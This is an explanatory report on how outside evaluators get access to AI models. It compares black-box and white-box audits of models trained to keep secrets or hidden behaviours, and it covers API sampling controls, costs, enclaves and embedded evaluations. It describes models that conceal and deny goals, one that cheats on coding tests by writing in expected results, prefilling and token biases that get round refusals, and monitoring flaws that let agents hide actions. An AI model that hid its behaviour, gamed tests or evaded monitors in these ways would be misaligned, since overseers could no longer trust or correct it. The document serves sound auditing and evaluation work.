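*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) compared black-box and white-box methods on models trained to keep secrets. One model gives hints about a secret word but never says it, another answers as though it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it, and a third obeys coded instructions that it won't reveal. A separate, smaller model then tries to guess the secret from what each method finds.

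The white-box methods look for words or concepts in the activations. They beat simple baselines, but a black-box method called prefilling did better in all three settings. With prefilling, the researcher writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue.

In a larger comparison in 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each version and made ten guesses at its behaviour. The agent always had ordinary chat, and the team added one tool at a time. Some of the black-box tools came in two forms, with and without a helper model that writes many varied prompts for the agent.

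| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's next message, or continuing plain text | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent, Petri | No | 30.9% |
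| Shifting activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

With the same access, continuing plain text succeeded about 35% of the time without the helper and 58% with it. On its own, the agent did not use this tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. How auditors use a permission can therefore matter more than which permission they have.

The value of white-box tools depended on how the team had trained the model. They helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, the five white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. The team had developed its tools on some of these models, so the gain may be overstated. On models with the stronger training against confessing, white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than plain chat. The hardest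 group combined that stronger training with behaviour learned from example conversations, and no tool of any kind beat plain chat there by more than 2.1 points.

Results in individual cases were also mixed. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In the easiest version, the agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features people can label. Another white-box tool, which describes activations in words, brought the figure to 14, and two black-box tools with a helper brought it to 15. A different model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but when the agent had the model write the user's messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent followed that clue.

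Even useful evidence didn't always lead the agent to an answer. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. Misleading evidence did more damage. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on them. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to use their tools better, so these results may reflect Haiku 4.5's ability as much as the value of activations.

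Neither comparison shows that black-box access is better than white-box access. An auditor with the weights can use prefilling and every other black-box tool in the table, and could combine them with white-box tools, but this experiment didn't test such combinations. The best-performing tools also need more than ordinary chat access. Cywiński and colleagues class them as black-box because they use only text, but acknowledge that letting the model complete a user's message goes beyond standard API access. A developer could grant these permissions, like permission to edit a model's reasoning, without exposing any activations.

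### Can more queries replace deeper access?

Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and compute can sometimes replace one another. They suggest that a company unwilling to give access to its model's internals might offer more data or compute instead. Charnock and colleagues set separate minimums for model access, information and time at each level, so an evaluator with only black-box access can't reach AL2 by working for an extra month.

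The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because model access is the only resource they share. Goyal and colleagues didn't test whether documents or a longer evaluation could make up for hidden layers, and Charnock and colleagues didn't measure what extra queries are worth. More time allows more queries, but only up to the developer's rate limits. Charnock and colleagues also accept that one kind of model access can partly substitute for another, since they value log-probabilities partly for reducing variance that evaluators would otherwise need more samples to overcome.

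Researchers value deeper access mainly because it allows different techniques. In the swapped-answer task, more queries made estimates of the fairness gap more precise, but they couldn't help a probe that saw only predictions to spot a swapped answer. A company could therefore reasonably offer extra queries in place of hidden layers for an audit that measures the fairness gap, but not for one that looks for swapped answers.

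Lie detection falls between the two. On average, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers scored 0.90 and 100 transcripts with one hidden layer scored 0.92, so the extra data almost made up for the missing layer. The average hides large differences between the models:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 |
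| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 |

An auditor who accepted the extra transcripts instead of the layer would have done slightly better on Mistral, equally well on Gemma and much worse on Qwen. Nobody could have known this beforehand without access to the layers of all four models, and only the company that owns a closed model has that access. A regulator who wanted to allow such substitutions could ask the company to run the comparison on its own model, but would have to trust the company's figures or have someone with deeper access check them.

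## Sampling controls, tools, money and time

Extra queries can make up for a lack of access to hidden layers only if the evaluator can pay for them and the API allows the experiment. Most taxonomies that rank access treat querying as a single level near the bottom. They rarely give separate levels to settings, tools, prices and contract terms, which also affect what a researcher can learn from queries.

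### Seven controls over a reply

In the bleach example, three of these controls change the probabilities of the next token:

| Setting | "No" | "Yes" | "Maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (temperature of 1) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Temperature of 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| Top-p of 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token bias of −100 on "No" | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |

A business that sets the temperature to 2 gets the dangerous "Yes" more often than a tester who can't change the setting. If no customer can change the temperature either, the tester loses less, because the product always runs at the same one. But the tester still can't repeat an earlier study that used a temperature of 0.

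Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, then drops the rest. At 0.6, "No" reaches the threshold by itself, so the dangerous answer is dropped. A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. To find out how much of a model's bad behaviour comes from unlikely tokens, a researcher has to compare results with and without such a cut-off.

A seed is a number that fixes the random draws, so the same request should give the same reply. Suppose a researcher rewords the bleach question and the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.245 to 0.199. With separate draws for each wording, the difference between a pair of replies has a variance of 0.245 × 0.755 + 0.199 × 0.801 = 0.344. With the same draws, the variance can fall to 0.046 × 0.954 = 0.044, because as few as 4.6% of pairs differ. The study then needs about an eighth as many samples. This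 paired experiment requires seeds, and its advantage shrinks in long replies, which diverge after the first different token.

A token bias, the same setting as the logit bias in the 2024 attacks, can suppress "No". The toy model is then almost three times as likely to answer "Yes" as "Maybe". An evaluator could block the usual opening words of a refusal in the same way and see what the model writes instead.

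Prefilling lets an evaluator write the start of the model's reply. Without it, the evaluator can't test whether a model that has begun to give dangerous instructions would stop partway.

Scoring gives the probability that a model assigns to text the researcher supplies. Without scoring, a researcher who suspects that a model was trained on a test can't check whether the model assigns much higher probabilities to the original questions than to paraphrases.

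With raw text completion, the model continues a document that has no chat format around it. A researcher can give it half a forum post and have it write the rest, whereas a chat interface would present the same text to the model as a message to answer.

### What the APIs offered then and now

Bucknall and Trager recorded what the commercial APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered on August 10, 2023. Much of that is unavailable in newer models. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, as of November 2026, requests must leave out temperature, top-p and log-probabilities unless reasoning is turned off, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow. OpenAI's page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, also rules out fine-tuning and the older interface for completing raw text.

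OpenRouter, which resells access to models, reports in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. A blog post by the software developer Schmalbach reports the same of Gemini 3.6 Flash and one other Google model, citing Google's migration guide. The evidence on seeds is less complete. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* includes a sample request that sets a seed for Gemini 3.5 Flash. An unofficial reference by mixaill76 lists seeds and token biases among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models, up to GPT-5.2, reject.

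In the table, a dash means that these sources don't cover the item.

| Control | OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Anthropic, 2023 | Claude Sonnet 5, 2026 | Google, 2023 | Gemini Flash, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Yes | No | Yes | No | – | Not on 3.6 |
| Top-p | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Not on 3.6 |
| Top-k | – | – | Yes | No | Yes | Not on 3.6 |
| Seeds | – | Not up to GPT-5.2 | – | – | – | Yes on 3.5 |
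| Token biases | Yes | Not up to GPT-5.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Log-probabilities | Five likeliest tokens | No | No | – | No | – |
| Scoring a given text | Withdrawn that year | No | No | – | No | – |
| Raw text completion | – | No | – | – | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Base GPT-3 models | No | By individual request | – | No | – |

Prefilling has no row because the 2023 catalogue doesn't list it and OpenAI's two pages on Astra don't mention it.

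The table probably exaggerates the change at OpenAI. The 2023 columns show whether a company offered a feature on any of its models, whereas the 2026 columns mostly describe one model each. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's fine-tuning service covered only the older GPT-3, not GPT-4, its best model. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna apparently still accept temperature and top-p, but only with reasoning off, so a researcher can't vary the temperature while studying the model's reasoning.

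The Anthropic and Google columns don't cover those companies' best models. Anthropic's *Migration guides* now include Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 and a newer Sonnet, and Google's column covers Flash, its lighter line.

Still, Anthropic's newer models give users less control over sampling. Anthropic's *Release Notes* for August 2025 announced that Claude Opus 4.1 would accept temperature or top-p but not both. The news site gentic.news reports that Opus 4.7, from April 2026, returns an error if a user changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. Sonnet 5 ignores such changes, which is worse for research than an error. Someone who sent it the bleach question at five temperatures would get five similar sets of answers and might conclude that temperature made no difference.

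A fixed setting is less of a problem if researchers know its value. According to mixaill76's list, OpenAI's older reasoning models have a fixed temperature of 1, so repeated sampling estimates the model's own probabilities. That is enough for testing the product as customers get it.

The narrowing also affects what counts as deep access. Charnock and colleagues put the choice of sampling algorithm at AL2, their grey-box level, though in 2023 any paying customer of the three companies had some such choice.

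### Tools, reasoning and filters

The 2023 catalogue has no entry for tools, but GPT-6 Astra can search the web, run code, use a computer and call functions that the researcher writes. Researchers need access to tools to study agents, which are models that act over many steps. For example, to test whether a model would move money without permission, an evaluator can write a fake banking tool and record what the model does with it. The evaluator couldn't observe this directly through an interface that only returns text.

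The scaffolding, which is the software and instructions that turn a model into an agent, also affects the result. OpenAI warns that Astra tends to stop and ask questions where users may expect it to carry on, and supplies prompts that make it persist. An evaluator who doesn't use these prompts could mistake Astra's stopping for a lack of ability. OpenAI also monitors Astra's use for signs of misalignment, so a researcher who deliberately provokes bad behaviour might set off an alert.

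Evaluators who get access to tools don't automatically get access to the model's reasoning. According to gentic.news, Opus 4.7's reasoning is hidden by default, with a summary available as an option. An evaluator with only the summary may see that an agent made a transfer but not the thought that led to it.

Safety filters can stop a study unrelated to attacking the model. *Model access for third-parties*, an online post from mid-2026, drew complaints about these filters from outside researchers. One wrote that cybersecurity safeguards had been a "huge issue" for work on controlling untrustworthy AI, even with Claude Opus 4.8. Another, a strategy researcher, found that Fable often blocked work that consisted of reviewing documents and thinking through problems. A third could set off a filter by steering the conversation to a certain kind of neural network in the chat product, but not through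 the API. These are anecdotes, and some of the researchers couldn't tell which filter had stopped them.

A few evaluators can get the filters removed. Commenters on the post noted that METR had reported testing GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards before its release, while Apollo Research had no version of Fable without the filters on AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that relax cybersecurity restrictions for approved organisations, but the commenter who listed these programmes knew of no equivalent for AI research.

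### What a budget buys

In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, or half that for batches of requests that could wait.

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate, to within 10%, how often Astra gives a dangerous answer to one prompt, and the true rate is one in a thousand. This takes 99,900 samples. If each uses 500 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, including the reasoning, the cost per sample is

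$$500 \times \frac{\$10}{10^6} + 1{,}000 \times \frac{\$50}{10^6} = \$0.055$$

| Study | Samples per prompt | Typical error | Standard price | Batch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt | 99,900 | 10% | $5,495 | $2,747 |
| 100 prompts | 99,900 | 10% | $549,450 | $274,725 |
| 100 prompts on a $10,000 budget | 3,636 | 52% | – | $10,000 |

The evaluator with $10,000 has the same access level as the one with $500,000. But the estimates from the $10,000 evaluation are off by about half, and the evaluator would probably see no dangerous answers to two or three of the 100 prompts.

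Cheaper methods help only a little. OpenAI's discount on recently processed input would save at most 8% at the standard price, because most of the money goes on output. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5 at half of Astra's prices, but an evaluator studying Astra can't substitute results from Opus 5. Log-probabilities would save less than they do for a model that answers at once, because a reasoning model's answer depends on the reasoning it happens to write first, so the evaluator would still have to sample many chains of thought.

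Rate limits affect how long the same study takes. The full version for 100 prompts needs about ten million requests and 15 billion tokens. OpenAI's lowest paid tier for Astra allows a million tokens a minute, so the study would take more than ten days. An evaluator who gets a week before release would run out of time. The highest tier allows 15,000 requests a minute, so the study would take about 11 hours. OpenAI moves customers up automatically as they use and spend more. The half-price batches are also harder to use on the lowest tier, which can queue only 3 million tokens for them, compared with 15 billion on the highest.

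### Keeping the version and publishing the result

A company may retire a closed model before a study of it is finished, and outsiders then can't buy more queries at any price. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives the model's launch date as April 16, 2026, and says Amazon's cloud service will keep it for at least a year. That is long enough for most experiments, but many doctoral projects take longer, and a replication might start only after the first paper comes out.

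Researchers also need to know which version of a model they are using. OpenAI says snapshots lock in one version of a model so that its behaviour stays consistent, but it lists Astra only as "gpt-6-astra", with no date or version number. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. They point out that a company might otherwise put one version through an evaluation and sell another. An identifier helps only if the company uses it honestly.

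Developers can also record an evaluator's test questions and train later models on them. Bucknall and colleagues give this as a reason why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, while the organisers withheld the fully private version.

Evaluators also need permission to publish what they find, including what access they had. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, someone who develops METR's test methods wrote that METR usually raises problems with access in its report on the model. The commenter guessed that METR would complain to the company before a release, and would tell the government if the missing access left a catastrophic risk unresolved. METR's agreement with the developer would determine what it could publish about access to a model already on sale.

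Some commenters defended keeping special access quiet, because publicity could attract hackers or lead other organisations to demand the same access. Others thought it was clearly bad that evaluators had agreed not to discuss it. The second view is more convincing for a test report, because an undisclosed filter on AI research could make a model look bad at such research.

### Credits without permission

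Researchers who can't afford the list price can apply for free seats or credits. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examines what happens after they get them. Lavinda started with 15 access programmes for academic and nonprofit researchers and recorded their public terms on September 19, 2026. To qualify, a programme had to provide frontier models, API access to them, or computing explicitly meant for AI. It also had to name such researchers as eligible, publish its terms openly, and be taking applications or have a future round.

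Ten programmes qualified, of which AI companies ran six, a public agency ran one, and universities or consortia ran three. Of the five that did not qualify, two offered general cloud credits without mentioning AI, and three had passed their deadlines. Each programme's terms were then coded in two separate passes, both assisted by AI models, and neither pass used the other's results.

Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements that a researcher's university would have to meet. Both passes found only three across the ten programmes. The terms were much vaguer about what happens after an award:

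| What the public terms leave open | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| How long access lasts | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Who is liable for its use | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| How to measure use or results | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Whether the researcher can start without further action by the institution | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Lavinda uses the term "authorisation gap" for the difference between receiving access and having permission for the intended research. The figures in the last row are weaker evidence for this gap than they look, because they combine definite obstacles with possible and unclear ones, and the two passes put only five of the ten programmes in the same category. The first pass found one definite obstacle, in Anthropic's Claude Team Plan for Scientists, and the second found none.

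Lavinda's own case best illustrates how an award can stall. An AI company had awarded her a workspace with 25 seats for a research group at a US university, where policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data, and got an automatic ticket. She had no substantive answer after 18 days, and still had none when the paper came out. One case can't show how often this happens. Lavinda also took part in the events she describes, and she withholds the original documents to keep the university anonymous.

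She wants programmes to report how many awards lead to any use, how long that takes, and whether the institution has cleared the work. Similarly, a developer could report both when it granted an evaluator access and when the evaluator first ran a successful test. This would expose the faulty interfaces and low query limits that Brundage and colleagues describe.

### Equal access for outsiders

*Model access for third-parties* proposes a more ambitious standard, under which outside safety researchers, auditors, forecasters and some other groups would have the same models as developers' employees. These groups would mainly use the models for their own work, and the paper warns that even a short delay in access could become a large disadvantage.

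Let $U(T)$ be how much the best internal model speeds up research at time $T$. If outsiders get each model after a delay of $\delta$, insiders' advantage is

$$\frac{U(T)}{U(T-\delta)}$$

If $U$ grows exponentially at a steady rate $g$, this ratio is always $e^{g\delta}$. If the growth rate keeps rising, the same delay puts outsiders at a greater disadvantage each year. The post illustrates this with a forecast from AI Futures, a forecasting group.

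| Forecast date | Speed-up for insiders | Speed-up for outsiders three months behind | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | About 2 | 1.4 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 9 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 20 |

The author expects these figures to exaggerate the gap, because they describe software research and outsiders often do other work. The figures also depend on a forecast of extreme acceleration. With steady growth, the case for equal access would remain but be much less urgent.

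The post ranks five possible causes of unequal access from most to least serious: models that developers never release, delays before release, safeguards, price and rate limits, and a lack of fine-tuning and similar techniques. Price ranks low because the author expects philanthropists to be able to spend billions of dollars on AI work if developers sell it without a markup. Such funding might help a large safety organisation but would do little for the evaluator who can afford 3,636 samples per prompt.

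Several commenters disagreed with parts of the argument. One pointed out that studying a model requires different access from using it. A researcher with the same chat product as an employee still can't prefill replies, fine-tune the model or read its activations. The commenter considered access for study about as important as access for use.

Another doubted that companies would stop releasing their best models, since they need the revenue. The author had called it plausible, with a chance of about 10%, that the mid-2026 models would be the last generation on general sale. OpenAI has since added GPT-6 Astra to its API, which supports the sceptic so far.

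Security is a harder objection, because every additional user could cause a leak. A supporter of the proposal replied that companies will need systems that stay safe even if an employee turns against them, and that the same systems would protect against outsiders. The supporter thought companies could avoid any large increase in risk if only one outsider had access for every five employees who did. But those security systems mostly don't exist yet. Some commenters also believed that outsiders now need government approval to get unreleased models, so developers may be unable to agree to equal access on their own.

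The proposal also leaves open who counts as an outsider. Its list includes METR, grantmakers and academic laboratories but not the public, and the author accepts that giving access to three to five organisations might provide most of the benefit. If companies choose which organisations get access, those organisations have a reason not to annoy the companies. The case for equal access is strongest for evaluators who check a developer's safety claims, because their need for it doesn't depend on any forecast about the speed of research.

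### Terms of service or kinds of access?

A critic could reply that a taxonomy of access should cover only what a researcher can do with a model. On this view, prices, rate limits and publication clauses are terms of service, and a taxonomy that included them could never be complete.

The distinction helps show who can solve a problem. A funder can pay for more samples, and a developer can raise a rate limit without exposing anything new about the model. Neither would let a researcher prefill replies on an API that doesn't allow it, so that researcher lacks a kind of access. Lavinda's problem was with the university, and no change to the developer's API would have solved it. Publication clauses affect what everyone else learns, so they matter most when the public or a regulator has to rely on the result.

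The distinction matters much less for judging a finished test. If an evaluator finds no dangerous answers in 3,636 samples, the evidence is the same whether the budget, the rate limit or the contract ended the test there.

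## Giving deep access without handing over the weights

The simple ladder puts weights near the top because anyone who holds them can do almost everything on the steps below. But with the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues define, auditors can run any process on a model without being able to copy its parameters, because the developer keeps the weights and runs the experiments on its own machines. Casper and colleagues suggest preventing copying through software interfaces, secure research environments and legal duties like those of auditors in other industries.

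Taken literally, the two halves of the definition conflict, because "any process" includes printing out the weights. Blocking that one command isn't enough. In the toy model, suppose a researcher can read the last layer's activations for two prompts, (2, 1) and (1, 3), along with the logits of "No", which are 2 and 1. If the two weights for "No" are $a$ and $b$, then

$$2a + b = 2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad a + 3b = 1$$

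The only solution is $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which are the real weights. The same method works on the other tokens. In LLaMA 7B, 4,096 independent lists of activations, with their logits, would be enough to recover all 131 million weights in the final table. The 2024 attacks, which used only the outputs, could recover that table only up to an unknown transformation.

A workable version therefore has to limit what the researcher gets back. There are four main forms:

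| Form | What the researcher sends | Where the work happens | What comes back | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote experiment | Code that reads or changes activations | The host's servers | Values the researcher asked to save | Weights, if the host returns enough raw values |
| Training interface | Examples and a way of scoring them | The host's servers | Scores, samples, and sometimes the trained changes | A version of the model without safeguards |
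| Secure enclave | Encrypted tests | A protected processor | An agreed result, such as a score | Whatever the result or a hardware flaw reveals |
| On-site work | People | The developer's offices | Notes and a report | Whatever the people remember |

### Sending an experiment to the model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service led from Northeastern University, runs experiments on open-weight models for researchers who don't have the hardware. It has hosted models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, which needs at least $200,000 of processors. NDIF's leader, David Bau, is one of Casper's co-authors.

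Researchers write their experiments with a free programming library called nnsight. To repeat the bleach experiment from earlier, a researcher would write a short program that runs the question about water, stores the activations from one layer, runs the question about ammonia, and swaps in the stored activations at the same layer. The library records these instructions and sends them to NDIF. NDIF's servers run the model, carry out each instruction when the calculation reaches the right layer, and return only the values the researcher marked for saving. In this experiment, that could be a single number, the probability of "Yes".

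Sending the code to the model also saves a lot of data transfer. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the layer outputs for a 1,000-token prompt take up about 4.1 gigabytes. A probe that reads one layer has about 16,000 weights, or 33 kilobytes, so it is much easier to send the probe to the server and get back one score per prompt.

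NDIF doesn't have to protect the weights of these models, because anyone can download them. A developer of a closed model could run a similar service with a cap on the data it returns. If a model had a trillion weights of one byte each and the cap were a megabyte a day, copying them all would take about 2,700 years. Probe scores would fit easily under the cap, but returning the raw activations for that one prompt would take 11 years. A cap wouldn't protect short secrets, such as the width of a layer or the text of a system prompt.

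### Training on someone else's machines

Tinker, a service that the AI company Thinking Machines launched in October 2025, does something similar for fine-tuning. Users run a training program on their own computers and leave the heavy calculation to Tinker's servers. At each step, the program sends a batch of examples and specifies how to score them. The servers run the model, compute the gradients, and return the score and the log-probabilities of the training text. The program then sends a command to update the model, and can request samples to show what has changed.

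Tinker gives users more control than uploading a file of examples to an ordinary fine-tuning API, because they can change the data or the scoring after every step. It supports both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees had wanted to compare. But it launched with open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba, so it wouldn't have helped anyone who needed to study OpenAI's models.

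Tinker leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If $W$ is a table of weights with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the trained version is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $r$ is small. With $d$ = 4,096 and $r$ = 8, the addition has 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original table. Many users can share one copy of the model, each with their own addition.

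A developer could let an evaluator keep the addition, since it is of little use without the original model. The greater danger is that an evaluator can train away the refusals and then query a frontier model on the server without safeguards. The developer still has to trust the evaluator not to misuse the model, even though the developer has kept the weights. Tinker also doesn't show users the model's activations, so neither its kind of access nor NDIF's can be ranked above the other.

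### Secrets on both sides

These services protect the model's owner, but an evaluator who uses one on a closed model has to send test questions to the company under test. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators need privacy too, and that current methods rarely provide it. Developers might train on the test questions, and questions about cyberattacks may contain information that would be dangerous if it leaked. A developer who knows the evaluator's methods and measures could also prepare for them without seeing the questions.

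They define the problem with sets. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ what the evaluator requires from the owner. Let $P_E$ be what the evaluator wants to keep private and $R_M$ what the owner requires from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when

$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing$$

The evaluator and the developer each need information from the other, so giving only one of them full access would not be enough. An evaluator may need activations that the developer wants to hide, while the developer wants to read the evaluator's code before it runs near the weights. The information they need also includes assurances, such as proof that the evaluator is testing the model the company sells.

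A secure enclave could help with both halves. It is a protected part of a processor that keeps data and code hidden even from the machine's owner. An evaluation would go roughly like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that runs the tests and releases only a score.
2. The processor loads the program and produces a signed record of exactly which program it loaded.
3. Each side checks the record, then sends its secrets in encrypted form: the weights from the developer and the questions from the evaluator.
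4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the tests and releases the score.

A score out of 200 has 201 possible values, so it carries less than eight bits of information. Even a dishonest program would need about a trillion runs to leak a trillion one-byte weights through such scores. But the evaluator also learns very little from a score. An evaluator who finds something odd usually wants to read the transcripts and try a new experiment, and each extra result the enclave releases reveals more about the model or the tests. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Cryptographic methods that calculate directly on encrypted data reduce the need for that trust, but they are generally far slower.

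*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) divides the technical problem into five parts. In an enclave test, these would roughly mean that neither side sees the other's data (input privacy), nobody can reconstruct the data from the score (output privacy), the weights belong to the right model (input verification), the score comes from the agreed program (output verification), and neither side can change the rules alone (flow governance). The hardware's signed record helps with output verification but not input verification, because an enclave can run the agreed program on the wrong model.

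Tlaie and Farrell want developers to combine enclaves with contracts, secure on-site work and differential privacy, a method that adds noise to results to hide individual records. They also want national authorities to accredit evaluators. Like Bucknall and colleagues, they offer enclaves as a possible solution, but it is still unclear how well an enclave would work for a long investigation of a frontier model.

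### Risks that remain when the weights stay put

Hurel and colleagues sort the security risks of outside evaluation into seven categories: model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, safety bypass, accidental exposure, credential compromise and access persistence. Keeping the weights on the developer's machines mainly protects against model theft. An evaluator could still learn how to get past a safeguard, train an imitation of the model on its replies, or expose a password that lets a criminal run the same remote experiments as the evaluator.

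Their framework rates the risks of each type of access, matches them with technical, procedural or contractual controls, and assigns each control to the developer, the evaluator or both. It separates reading a model's internals from changing them. This is useful for remote experiments because researchers who can only read activations cannot tamper with the model, though they may still be able to copy parts of it. The controls follow general security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date.

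The framework covers only closed models and leaves out access by government regulators. Hurel and colleagues describe their severity ratings as indicative and expect to revise them. The ratings came from workshops with experts, including some from AI companies. They are informed judgments about what might go wrong, and a developer couldn't use them to calculate whether an enclave is worth its cost.

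### Working inside the company

Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but considered it unfeasible in 2025. In March 2026, METR showed that it was possible with a three-week pilot at Anthropic that tested the monitoring of AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al.) reports that METR found that changing a single setting made Anthropic's software misclassify an agent's activity, which made the activity much less likely to be monitored. Nobody could have found that flaw by studying the model's weights, because it was in the software around the model. A remote copy of the software might not have had the same flaw, since companies often update their internal systems.

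Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work can be safer as well as deeper. Remote evaluators need credentials that work over the internet, and attackers often break in with stolen credentials. On site, a company can supply the computers, escort visitors and check what they take away. Other industries already do this. Inspectors from the European Central Bank get a lockable room and read-only access to the systems of the bank they're inspecting. Some senior US bank examiners can't take paid work from a bank for a year after supervising it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a similar rule might make embedded evaluators less likely to carry secrets to a rival than employees, who may be free to join one immediately.

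In another pilot, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could examine internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them escorted and lent them devices that stayed in the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

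These two pilots are the best evidence that embedded work finds problems other evaluations miss. They don't show how often it does, because both covered monitoring systems that outsiders had barely examined before, and the first few people to look may have found the easiest flaws.

### From pledges to contracts

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting company Accenture as a partner, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. The evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models develop during training, speak directly to staff, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The details of the arrangement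 were still unsettled, but Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

OpenAI's agreements of November 16 are smaller but more specific. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each assessor will do. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and its monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models during training.

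Goodfire's work could give outsiders the deepest access yet to the internals of a closed frontier model. In January, the survey behind the three Access Levels found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on such a model. But OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

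Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that any embedded assessment must answer. The table's last column applies them to Apollo's pilot, using terms that Mowshowitz quotes and those in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

| Question | Options | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Agent monitoring; security controls; model alignment | Alignment, and whether safeguards would detect subversion |
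| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure; staff; documents | Code, data, training records, queries to checkpoints, approved staff |
| How long does it last? | Fixed; flexible; continuous | Four months |
| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses; periodically; after an event; unannounced | One agreed pilot |
| What are the terms? | Access rights; security; independence; legal protection | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI may withhold items for technical, security or commercial reasons |
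| What do they publish? | Nothing; a statement; a summary; a detailed report | Two reports, with redactions |
| Who hears about serious problems? | No formal route; a senior employee; an oversight body; a government | Not mentioned in these accounts |

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter, and access equal to that of employees who do similar work. Apollo's pilot falls short on continuous assessment and equal access. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complain that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation, so employees are unlikely to report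 something awkward that way. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defends a narrower design, in which the developer makes specific safety claims and the evaluator tries to verify or refute them. One of the four claims in the pilot is that training didn't reward subversion. When a claim is precise, both sides know which records the evaluator needs. But an evaluator who checks only agreed claims may miss problems that nobody thought to make a claim about. Free conversation with staff would help with that, but the pilot restricts it more than anything else.

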